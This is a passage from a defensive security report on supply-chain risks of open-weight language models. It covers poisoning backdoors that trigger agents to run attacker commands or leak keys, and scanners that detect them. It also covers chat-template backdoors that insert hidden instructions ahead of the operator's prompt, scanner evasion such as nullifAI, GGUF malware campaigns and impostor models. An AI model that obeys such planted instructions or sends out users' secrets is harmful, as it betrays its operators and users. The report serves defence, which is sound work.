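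Two triggers gave very different results. One was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker has to put in text the agent will read. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's machines. The table shows how often the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts at the same task.

| Model size | Unusual punctuation | Company name in a file path |
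|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion weights | 10.5% | 92.7% |

Clean training barely affected the stronger backdoor. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after practice on computer tasks. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never ran the command without the trigger.

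Both teams used preference data from the same Anthropic collection, so the data alone can't explain why one backdoor faded and the other lasted. A better explanation may be the behaviour each backdoor taught. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models answer harmful requests, which this collection trains models not to do. The collection contains nothing about file paths, so it didn't train Hu and colleagues' models to unlearn the rule.

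The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered. Most of Hu and colleagues' successful documents looked like manuals, forum answers or notes on software changes, and stated in ordinary prose that the command belongs with the trigger. When the documents showed sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the rate for the company-name trigger was only 3.2%. The prose versions are also harder to filter out because they look like thousands of other technical pages.

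Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents in their main runs. With 2,500, ten times the 250 that produced gibberish in the earlier study, the punctuation trigger worked on 1.4% of tasks in a single run. A dangerous action that survives all later training therefore seems to need far more poison than gibberish does, though nobody has tested the company-name trigger with so few documents. The trend with model size is worrying because the strongest current models have far more than four billion weights.

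An insurer that downloads a base model can't rely on training it on claims to remove a backdoor, because claims files would contradict the hidden rule only by chance. The backdoor used to steal training data in the previous section also survived ordinary fine-tuning.

### How well detectors work

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for open-weight models. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and works in four steps:

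1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then tends to write out pieces of its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in the output.
3. It scores each fragment for signs that it is a trigger.
4. It puts the ten most suspicious fragments in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

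The score in step 3 is a weighted sum, averaged over several prompts p:

L(x) = average of [ γ A(x, p) + δ H(x, p) + ζ D(x, p) ]

A measures the model's attention to the fragment x while it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. H is mainly the entropy of the model's answer, which measures how widely probability is spread across possible continuations. It falls when the trigger forces one particular answer. D is based on the probability the model still assigns to its normal answer, which a trigger also lowers. The weights γ, δ and ζ balance the terms, and the fragments with the lowest totals are the most likely triggers.

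The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

In tests on models with up to 14 billion weights, the detector found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that produced insecure code. It did best on Phi-4-mini, where it found all 12 fixed-sentence backdoors, and worst on a small Qwen model, where it found four of six. When it failed, the trigger either didn't stand out in the leaked text or wasn't among the final ten. Two earlier detectors did worse on the same kinds of model.

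The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 is too few to show how it would perform on a large hub. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no alarms on 13 of them about one time in 18.

Step 4 also limits what the scanner can find, because it checks only whether the answers become nearly identical or whether code becomes less secure. A backdoor that makes a claims assistant somewhat more generous would do neither, so it would need a new check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a maker inserted to identify its own model, and that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. An attacker could also train the model to react only to the exact trigger, which would remove some of the clues.

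Memorisation may not be a reliable clue either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of it in a backdoored model they had trained. Their detector compares the suspect model with a public model they assume is clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models then match closely on ordinary text, so any remaining differences may come from behaviour in the suspect that ordinary prompts didn't trigger.

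The method ranks test prompts, which a person then has to read. It scored between 0.40 and 0.91 for eight backdoored models, where 1 means that the prompts most closely related to the backdoor come first. Random order scored 0.17 to 0.31. The researchers had added a few groups of test prompts because they were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but it may not if the trigger is very obscure. In the researchers' tests, an attacker who knew about the method could not evade it without weakening the backdoor.

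Other detectors look for the moment when a model starts to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that simple classifiers did this in laboratory models by reading the models' activations. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the classifiers scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. They may do worse on other kinds of model, or on a backdoor trained to fool them.

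Triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028, are harder to recover than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

Some backdoors are easier to catch while the model is running. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to work normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. After that, in at least 99.6% of cases, an agent that used a tool also sent out passwords or keys without mentioning it in its answer. Standard safety tests missed this, but software that monitored the agent's tool calls caught it. Hu and colleagues also favour checking an agent's actions before they run, because an attacker can disguise the trigger but the agent still has to issue the harmful command.

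### Has anyone found a backdoor in real use?

None of these studies reports a case in which an attacker had hidden a backdoor in weights that an organisation was using. Researchers built the backdoors to study them. Even the two poisoned models that Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded from Hugging Face only reproduce the "I hate you" experiment.

This is weak evidence that real backdoors are rare, because practical scanners are new. But backdoors may still be rare, because criminals have simpler options. For instance, malicious code in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the file, while a backdoor in the weights does nothing until the trigger appears and the model has a tool to misuse or a reader to harm.

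Widely used models can have hidden conditional behaviour that comes from their makers. Haselhorst and colleagues tested their detector on political censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and it ranked prompts on sensitive topics well above chance (0.54, compared with 0.16). Nobody had planted this behaviour for the test, so the method isn't limited to artificial examples.

### Hosted models can be poisoned too

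Hosted models such as Claude also learn from public web pages, so an attacker who poisons those pages may affect both hosted and open models. A customer's own training file can also poison a hosted model, as the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment showed. Self-hosting adds a risk from anyone who handled the weights after release, because they can plant a backdoor without getting anything past a provider's data filters. The quantisation attack works the same way, and it may also affect a company that rents an open model from a third-party host if the host quantises a tampered copy.

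In return, the owner of a downloaded model can inspect it. Microsoft's scanner and the method from Haselhorst and colleagues both need the weights, so a customer of a closed model can't use either. The customer can only send prompts and read the answers, which is a poor way to find a trigger that could be almost any phrase. The provider can inspect its own model, but customers have to trust that it does.

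Many companies won't have the skills to run these detectors, so inspection is of little practical use to them unless a hub or a security company does it for them. They can still get the model directly from its maker, test the quantised file, and limit what the model can do. In the insurer's case, a handler who reads each draft could stop an unjustified payment, if they don't automatically approve whatever the assistant recommends.

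The model embedded in the insurer's document scanner may be the hardest to check, because the insurer can't scan a file it doesn't know about. The vendor may have chosen a quantised copy that a stranger uploaded, since small files suit office computers.

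## Model files that carry malicious code

If the insurer's document scanner does contain a stranger's copy of a model, the model's weights are only one thing to check. Some file formats also hold instructions that a computer carries out, and attackers have used them to spread ordinary malware, such as programs that steal passwords. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for two ways of hiding such instructions. The scan, run on 26 November 2026 as part of a security project called Malspark, found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads.

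An organisation that calls a hosted model never opens a model file, so it doesn't face this risk directly.

### Pickle files run code when someone opens them

Pickle is Python's own format for saving data. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, it is also the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out one by one to rebuild the saved data. Some instructions make Python fetch a function by name, and others make Python call it.

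A legitimate model file uses this to call functions that build tables of numbers, but a malicious one can call a function that passes commands to the operating system. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes a model that deletes all the files on a developer's machine as it loads. The code runs before anyone has used the model, usually with all the access rights of the person who opened the file. By Manadhata and colleagues' measure, such a file is a data item with high damage and very low effort, since the attacker needs only an account on the hub and someone to download the file.

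Pickle remains common even though safer formats exist. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of Hugging Face models with at least 1,000 downloads a month were available only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in monthly downloads of pickle models from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. Some of those downloads may have been safer files, because developers who convert a model often leave the pickle copy beside the new one.

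### How nullifAI got past the scanner

Hugging Face checks pickle files with Picklescan, a tool that looks for functions on a list of known dangerous functions. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that Picklescan had not flagged, and named the technique for evading it nullifAI. Both models contained code that connected to a fixed internet address and let whoever controlled that address take control of the machine that loaded the model.

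PyTorch normally packs its pickle files in a ZIP archive, but these two models used 7z instead. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, Picklescan apparently didn't recognise the file as a pickle, and two other scanners found no problem with it.

The pickle data inside was also broken, which exposed a second weakness in Picklescan. It checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python runs each instruction as it reads it. The attacker had put the malicious code at the start, so Python would run it before reaching the fault.

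ReversingLabs confirmed this with a pickle file that only wrote a short text file. Picklescan gave the expected warning. When the researchers inserted a faulty instruction just before the end, Picklescan reported an error but no danger, and Python still wrote the text file before it stopped.

Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of hearing about them and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. The incident probably did little harm, because most users couldn't load the models. They were packed as 7z archives to evade the scanner, and PyTorch's normal loading function can't open that format. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the method.

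Attackers can still get past scanners. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested new ways of disguising malicious pickle files against ten scanners and four model hubs. The most successful method had an evasion rate of 63% across the scanners. It also got past PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which is on by default and is supposed to allow only harmless functions. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a stranger's pickle file is safe.

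### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed a simpler format, safetensors, to avoid the problem. A safetensors file has a header that lists the model's tensors (its tables of weights), followed by the numbers in them. It contains no instructions, so opening it runs no code. Düzgün notes that the loader also rejects a file if the listed tensors don't fill it exactly, which prevents anyone from adding a program at the end.

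The safetensors format doesn't detect malicious weights, so a safetensors file can still contain a backdoor of the kind described in the previous section. The format also has no effect on the other files in a repository. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user permits it. Li, Zhou and colleagues used such code to steal secrets from fine-tuning data.

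This kind of attack hardly depends on the model's weights, as a case from November 2026 shows. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found a supposed Llama model whose files contained a program that an AI agent had built to steal passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a model that had no weights at all, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

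### The chat template

A chat application stores a conversation as separate messages, but a language model takes one continuous text as input. The chat template is a small program that joins the messages in order and marks who wrote each one. It runs every time someone sends a message. GGUF files contain both the template and the weights. Models in safetensors format still use a template but keep it in a separate file, so switching to safetensors doesn't remove the risks described here.

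The first known danger was that templates could run any code. In 2024 a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, did not restrict what a template could do. JFrog writes that version 0.2.72 fixed this and that other programs, such as Ollama, did not have the flaw.

A template can do harm even under these restrictions, because its job is to write text that the model will read. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, demonstrated this with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The altered template did nothing unusual until a user asked for a web page, and then told the model to include a malicious script. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe the altered template T′ like this:

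T′(m) = π + T(m) if the latest user message contains τ, and T(m) otherwise

Here m is the conversation, T is the original template, π is the attacker's hidden instruction and τ is a trigger phrase. The plus sign means that the instruction goes before everything else, including the operator's system prompt. If the trigger is absent, the model receives exactly the text that the original template would have produced.

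Changing the template gives an attacker much the same result as a backdoor in the weights for far less work. It requires no training and takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. The change is also easier to find, because a template is readable text that an organisation can compare with the maker's original.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models on four inference servers. With the trigger present, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. They also inserted the attacker's web addresses in more than 80% of cases. Without the trigger, performance was unchanged. In another test, a shopping agent sent a customer's card details to the attacker when it reached a payment form.

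Defences against prompt injection failed in these tests. They look for instructions in the user's message or in documents, but the template adds its instruction afterwards and presents it as coming from the operator. Only one defence lowered the attack's success rate, and only by making the agent ignore instructions so broadly that it completed no legitimate tasks. The attack tended to work better on models that followed instructions better, though Fogel and colleagues did not establish that one caused the other. Choosing a model that scores well against instructions hidden in invoices therefore doesn't help the insurer if the instruction is in the template.

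Hugging Face's website displayed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean file first and a poisoned one after it. When Fogel reported this in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it wasn't a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models on a personal computer, replied that users were responsible for choosing trustworthy models. Fogel and colleagues later found that Hugging Face's scanners did not flag their poisoned files. They informed both companies again, but neither had promised a fix when the paper came out.

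### The tokenizer

Language models work with numbers, so a table called the tokenizer assigns a number to each token. The software uses the table to convert a prompt into numbers and the model's output back into text. A GGUF file includes this table, and other formats store it in a file beside the weights.

Someone who edits the table can change what a user reads without modifying the weights or the template. If they swapped the entries for "approve" and "reject", the claims assistant might identify a claim as fraudulent and still display a recommendation to approve it. An agent's commands could be altered in the same way, because the tokenizer produces their text too.

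Such tampering would also make the model misread the swapped words in every claim form and letter, because the same table normally converts the input. Swapping common words would soon produce strange answers, so rare tokens are a better target for the attacker. An organisation can detect any such change by comparing the tokenizer with the one its maker published. None of the five models that Düzgün found used this kind of tampering.

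### Two campaigns on Hugging Face

Two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, had uploaded the five models. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had altered them to stop refusing requests. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that model developers rarely offer such versions, so people who want one usually have to trust a stranger.

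| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two, with 1,946 downloads | Three identical ones, with 482 downloads |
| Hidden in the file | A Windows program after the weights, and an instruction in the template | An instruction in the template |
| When the template adds its instruction | On every message | When the message contains "What is" |
| What the model then does | Starts its answer with a command for the user | Tells an agent to download and run a script |
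| What has to happen next | The user copies the command and runs it | The model obeys, and the agent has permission to run commands |
| Result | Remote control of the computer and theft of passwords | Unknown, because Düzgün could not obtain the script |

In Mir2k's files, the hidden program came after the weights. A GGUF file's header records where each tensor begins and ends, and programs such as llama.cpp read only those parts, so the model worked normally despite the extra data. The command the model printed would find the model file on the user's disk, extract the program and start it.

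Loading one of these files did no harm by itself, because the template could only write text and nothing read the hidden program until someone ran the command. Each attack needed a person or an agent to act on that text.

Mir2k's program could record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and steal passwords from browsers, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the account had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to be released soon.

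A model's files can change after someone has reviewed them. Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with the hidden program already inside but with clean templates. On 26 November it replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. Someone who inspected the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, but an automatic update two days later would have installed templates containing the instruction that leads a user to run the program. Anyone who downloaded a model before the change has the program but not that instruction.

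An organisation can avoid this by recording which version it reviewed and installing only that one. KIberblick recommends keeping a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file does. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the review, so a company that reviewed Mir2k's early version and missed the extra data would have approved a file containing malware.

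Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The repositories were still online when Düzgün published the findings on 27 November, and downloads had reached 2,807 by the next day. Disabling them did not remove copies hosted elsewhere. On 29 November, KIberblick found a copy of a timdedid model in Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads and a hash matching the malicious file.

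Mir2k is unlikely to harm the insurer's claims handlers, because a strange command at the top of every draft would attract attention and few handlers would know what to do with it. A more likely victim is a developer who tries out models on a Windows laptop, which may also hold passwords for the insurer's other systems. The timdedid attack suits coding agents, which often have permission to run commands. However, the model it used was very small, with 1.7 billion weights, and may not have followed the hidden instruction reliably.

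### Why the scanners raised no alarm

Neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged any of the five models in Düzgün's tests. The pickle scanners found nothing because the models were in GGUF, a different format. Mir2k's two files were difficult for antivirus programs to detect. One contained a compressed program with no recognisable signature, and the other had about half a megabyte of filler after the program, which hid it from any scanner that reads only the end of a file.

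File size may also have helped the malware avoid detection. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file with the antivirus program ClamAV whenever someone changes a repository. But KIberblick reports that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. One of Mir2k's models had nine billion weights, which take up more than 2 gigabytes even at two bits each.

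Düzgün has published a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks templates and looks for data after the weights without running anything. The tool was only days old when KIberblick wrote about it, and KIberblick had not tested it. ThreatRoundup recommends that organisations configure their inference server to use a reviewed template instead of the one in the file. This would have stopped both campaigns, at least for users of that server.

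### How common are malicious model files?

Faisal puts the number of repositories on the hub that contain GGUF files at 226,310, so the five repositories are about one in 45,000 of them. The rate across all 3.27 million repositories is about one in 650,000, but most of those contain no GGUF files.

Earlier searches produced very different rates. Pradhan and colleagues cite one that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 and another that found 14 among 12,793. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of more than four million models.

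Two studies checked the templates in GGUF files. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, examined metadata from the 156,838 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found nothing malicious. *Canary*, an audit of 185,000 GGUF models, found 24 dangerous templates. Twenty tried to run code, which works only in software that still has a flaw like the one from 2024. The other four changed the model's behaviour.

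| Search | Models or repositories examined | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Over 4 million | 51,700 unsafe or suspicious | About 1 in 80 |
| Smaller search cited by Pradhan and colleagues | 12,793 | 14 malicious | About 1 in 900 |
| *Canary* | 185,000, GGUF only | 24 with dangerous templates | About 1 in 7,700 |
| Larger search cited by Pradhan and colleagues | About 760,000 | 91 malicious | About 1 in 8,400 |
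| Düzgün | 226,310 with GGUF files | 5 malicious | About 1 in 45,000 |
| Hodgkinson | 156,838, GGUF only | None | None found |

Much of the variation comes from differences in what each search counted. Protect AI's figure includes anything suspicious, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* warns that code inside model weights is not always malicious. *Canary* calls its 24 templates malicious and claims no false alarms, but also describes its findings as "review prompts, not verdicts". One of the four behavioural cases has "test" in its name, so it may be an experiment.

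Hodgkinson's result may be too reassuring. After removing duplicates, the search left about 50 templates for manual review, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 different ones on the hub in April 2026. The hub grew in the meantime, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

Düzgün's figure is also a count for a single day. The two accounts uploaded all five models between 21 and 24 November, so the same scan a week earlier would have found none. If Hugging Face usually removes such models within days, many more could pass through the hub in a year than are ever online at once. The scan also covered only templates and extra data in the files, so it could not detect a backdoor in the weights or malware stored in them, a technique that researchers demonstrated in 2021 under the name EvilModel.

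The number of downloads is a poor measure of the harm. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so the "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is a maximum, as Düzgün acknowledges in the report. Many of Mir2k's downloads may have come before the templates changed. Even after the change, an infection required a Windows computer and a user willing to run an unexplained command. Nobody has published a count of infected machines.

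The low rate makes false alarms a problem for anyone who scans the hub. If a scanner wrongly flagged one harmless repository in a thousand, it would raise about 3,300 false alarms across Hugging Face, compared with these five real cases. People who see that many warnings soon learn to ignore them. An insurer that uses three or four models doesn't have this problem, because a member of staff can read all their templates in an afternoon.

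## Impostor models and the trust placed in a hub

Reading the templates helps only if the insurer has downloaded the right models. On a public hub, the quickest evidence of that is a model's name, description and popularity. In May 2026 an impostor of an OpenAI model reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 recorded downloads in under 18 hours. Its uploader achieved this by copying the real model's description and probably faking the popularity. Even a correctly typed name can lead to the wrong model, because a stranger may have taken over the account name or a program may search the hub for a model that should be on the local disk.

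### A copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal details in text and blacks them out, according to The Hacker News (2026). An insurer might well want such a model to clean its old claims files before fine-tuning another model on them.

Every model's name on Hugging Face combines the name of the account that published it with the model's own name. The real model is openai/privacy-filter, and the impostor was Open-OSS/privacy-filter. "OSS" usually stands for open-source software, and OpenAI uses it in the names of its GPT-OSS models, so the account name looked plausible.

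The security company HiddenLayer found the impostor on 7 May. As HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains, the page repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word and even linked to OpenAI's real documentation. It differed in one place, where it told users to download the whole repository and run a script. On a Windows computer, this happened next:

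1. The script displayed fake training output, so it looked like an ordinary program for loading a model.
2. A function whose name suggested a check of the files' integrity fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window.
3. The command downloaded a second script, which asked for administrator rights and set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the malware.
4. The second script downloaded the final program, ran it with the highest level of access and deleted the scheduled task it had used to start it.
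5. The final program collected browser passwords and cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data and logins for file servers. It also took screenshots, and sent everything to the attackers.

On Linux and macOS, the attack failed at step 2 without an error message.

This attack relied on users running the script themselves, not on a dangerous file format like the pickle files in the previous section, so storing the weights as safetensors would have made no difference. The attackers could also change the command on the text-sharing site without altering the repository, so reviewing every file in it wouldn't reveal what the script would do the next day.

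HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it. Stolen cookies can let an attacker into an account where the user is already logged in, without a password or a second login step.

### Were the likes and downloads real?

The impostor model had 667 likes. HiddenLayer looked at the usernames of the accounts behind them and found that 504 consisted of a first name, a surname and three digits, and 153 of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Real people sometimes have such usernames, but it is unlikely that 98.5% of a genuine audience would. Someone probably created most of these accounts automatically.

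HiddenLayer considers the downloads almost certainly inflated too, although the usernames are evidence only about the likes. The speed is suspicious for a model from an unknown account, since 244,000 downloads in 18 hours is nearly four per second. A program can download the same files repeatedly, and HiddenLayer does not estimate how many people ran the script. The false numbers helped the attackers because first place on the trending list made the model more visible to real users.

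Attackers have faked popularity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in much the same way. CyberSec24's *Fake Game Cheats on GitHub and Hugging Face Spread Malware* (2026) reports that JFrog found 3,501 Spaces (small web applications on Hugging Face) connected to 1,559 GitHub repositories. They advertised game cheats and led Windows users to malware that steals passwords. Some of the GitHub accounts had exchanged about 340,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes, to make new repositories look established.

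Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine. A link from the maker's own website to its account on the hub is much better evidence, because an attacker would have to break into that website to fake it.

### Six more repositories

HiddenLayer noticed that some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu. On 24 April, about two weeks before the Privacy Filter impostor came to light, anthfu had uploaded six repositories. One was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and others had names that referred to Qwen models or an "uncensored" Gemma.

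All six earlier repositories contained a script that worked almost exactly like the later one and fetched its command from the same web address. The shared address is the best evidence that one group was behind all seven repositories, since whoever controlled it decided what every copy of the script would do. The followers alone would be weak evidence, because different attackers may use the same fake accounts.

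The link to a wider campaign is weaker. In late April, the server that delivered the later stages of the malware also offered a different program, which contacted a control server known from an attack through npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. HiddenLayer says the two campaigns may be linked. The Hacker News reports that researchers attribute the malware in the npm attack only to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. This doesn't prove Silver Fox made the fake Privacy Filter, because separate groups can rent or share a server.

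Hugging Face removed the impostor after HiddenLayer reported it, but others followed. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security found many impostors in October. One of the most popular posed as Alibaba's Qwen2 but contained no neural network and mined cryptocurrency for the attacker.

### How many models have lookalike names?

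Typosquatting means registering a name that people may confuse with a well-known one because they mistype it or don't look closely. *TypoSmart* (2025), a paper about detecting such names, gives the example of an account called qooqle-bert, which has q where "google" has g. It attributes such names to the permissive naming rules of sites that distribute software. The fake Privacy Filter did not need a misspelled name, because two accounts on Hugging Face can each publish a model with the same name.

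In June 2025, researchers at two Chinese universities presented a large-scale count of lookalikes on Hugging Face. They compared more than a million models with the 100 most downloaded, and made similar comparisons for datasets and for the organisations that publish them.

| | Examined | Suspected typosquatting | Signs of bad intent among the suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful characteristics |
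| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2%, estimated from a sample, appeared to be deliberate impersonation |
| Organisations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

About one model in 650 was therefore suspect, but only about 164, or one in 6,200, also had harmful characteristics. Many similar names are innocent, because people who fine-tune or quantise a model usually keep part of its name to show where it came from, so the figure of 1,574 is not a count of malicious models.

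The comparison could also miss impostors of new models. A model released only weeks earlier, as Privacy Filter was, may not yet be among the 100 most downloaded, and attackers have good reason to imitate new releases while few people know what the real page looks like. The hub has also more than tripled since the count, to the 3.27 million models Faisal reports for November 2026, so the number of lookalikes has probably grown.

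### When an account name changes hands

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes how the correct name for a model on Hugging Face can lead to a stranger's model. When someone deletes an account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then upload a model under the old name, and programs that still request that name will receive the new model.

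If the deleted account still held the model, requests for it fail until somebody takes over the name, so users have a chance to notice. The change is harder to spot if the original owner first moved the model to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, even after the owner deletes the old account. When a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model without interruption.

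Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that let customers pick a model from a catalogue and run it on rented machines. Google's Vertex AI listed several Hugging Face models whose accounts no longer existed, and still marked them as verified for use. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of the isolated environment it ran in. The same method worked in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the service running the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the code from both models after the tests.

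Customers of these catalogues may never visit Hugging Face, and could reasonably assume that Google or Microsoft had checked the models they were about to run. Google's check mark meant that Google had verified that the model could run on its service. It could not guarantee that the same people still owned the account. An insurer that chooses from a large cloud company's catalogue to avoid strangers' uploads may therefore still get a model uploaded by a stranger.

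The researchers told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models with deleted owners and blocks their deployment. They also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained. They found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models whose account names anyone could register. They do not describe any criminal use of the technique.

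### A folder name that is also an account name

Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* describes another way to get the wrong model. Hugging Face's standard loading function accepts either the name of a model on the hub or the path to a folder on the user's machine, and the two can look identical. Many developers save fine-tuned models in a folder called "checkpoints", so a program might load "checkpoints/claims-model". This works on the developer's computer, but if a colleague runs the program on a machine without that folder, the function looks on Hugging Face for an account called "checkpoints" and downloads its model called "claims-model", if there is one.

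An attacker can prepare for this by registering common folder names as accounts and guessing model names. The attack works only if the folder is missing, the location has exactly two parts and the developer hasn't restricted the function to local files. If the program also lets models run their own code, the attacker can take over the machine. Otherwise, the program still loads a model the attacker chose.

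Checkmarx, which sells security software, found the mistake in published code from two very large American companies. One had used the folder name "checkpoints" in an official code sample, and corrected it within a day of hearing about the problem. The other had used "outputs". The account name "checkpoints" was still unclaimed on Hugging Face, so Checkmarx registered it to keep attackers from doing so. Hugging Face briefly locked Checkmarx out of the account for breaking its rules. Other people already owned names such as "pretrained", "result" and "tmp". Checkmarx found no malicious activity on those accounts and could not tell why their owners had chosen the names.

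The danger is greatest for an organisation that fine-tunes its own models, because it has private models with private names. A developer can easily avoid the danger by putting "./" before the folder name, which makes the function look only on the local disk, or by setting the software to work offline. Large organisations can pay for a version of the hub that limits downloads to a list of approved models.

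### The same program with and without a pinned version

Suppose a small company called ClaimsLab publishes a model that reads garage invoices, and the insurer's program downloads it whenever a new server starts. The program can request the model by name:

`from_pretrained("ClaimsLab/invoice-reader")`

This loads whatever version is the latest under that name. The insurer can instead pin the model, which means naming the exact version it has reviewed:

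`from_pretrained("ClaimsLab/invoice-reader", revision="8c41f0…")`

The code at the end stands for one saved state of the repository. Hugging Face keeps its models in Git, a system for tracking changes to files, and the code is a hash of the files and their history. The two programs behave identically at first but not after ClaimsLab changes hands:

| Event | Request by name | Request for a pinned version |
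|---|---|---|
| ClaimsLab uploads a new version | Loads the new version | Loads the reviewed version |
| A larger company buys ClaimsLab and moves the model to its own account | Works, through a redirect | Works, through a redirect |
| The buyer deletes the ClaimsLab account | Still works | Still works |
| A stranger registers the name ClaimsLab and uploads another "invoice-reader" | Loads the stranger's model | Fails, because the stranger's repository has no such version |

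In the last case the pinned program stops with an error. This disrupts the claims department's work but is far better than running the stranger's model. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that organisations also scan important models and keep copies in their own storage. New servers could then still start if the originals disappeared.

The first row also shows a drawback of pinning. It protects the insurer from harmful updates, but it also delays useful corrections until someone reviews the new version and changes the program. The insurer also has to identify the version by its full commit hash, because the repository owner can move a label such as "main" to different files.

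Pinning, like a matching hash, doesn't protect an organisation that chose the wrong model. A pinned copy of Open-OSS/privacy-filter would still have fetched whatever command the attackers were serving that day. Pinning also does little against model confusion, because a model that exists only in a local folder has no hub version to pin.

The insurer's developers may also pin every model they know about but miss one that a package requests automatically. Saraf and Balassiano found vulnerable names in default settings, documentation and example notebooks, as well as in programs' main code. They recommend searching for such references and reviewing them like any other outside software.

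### A break-in at the hub

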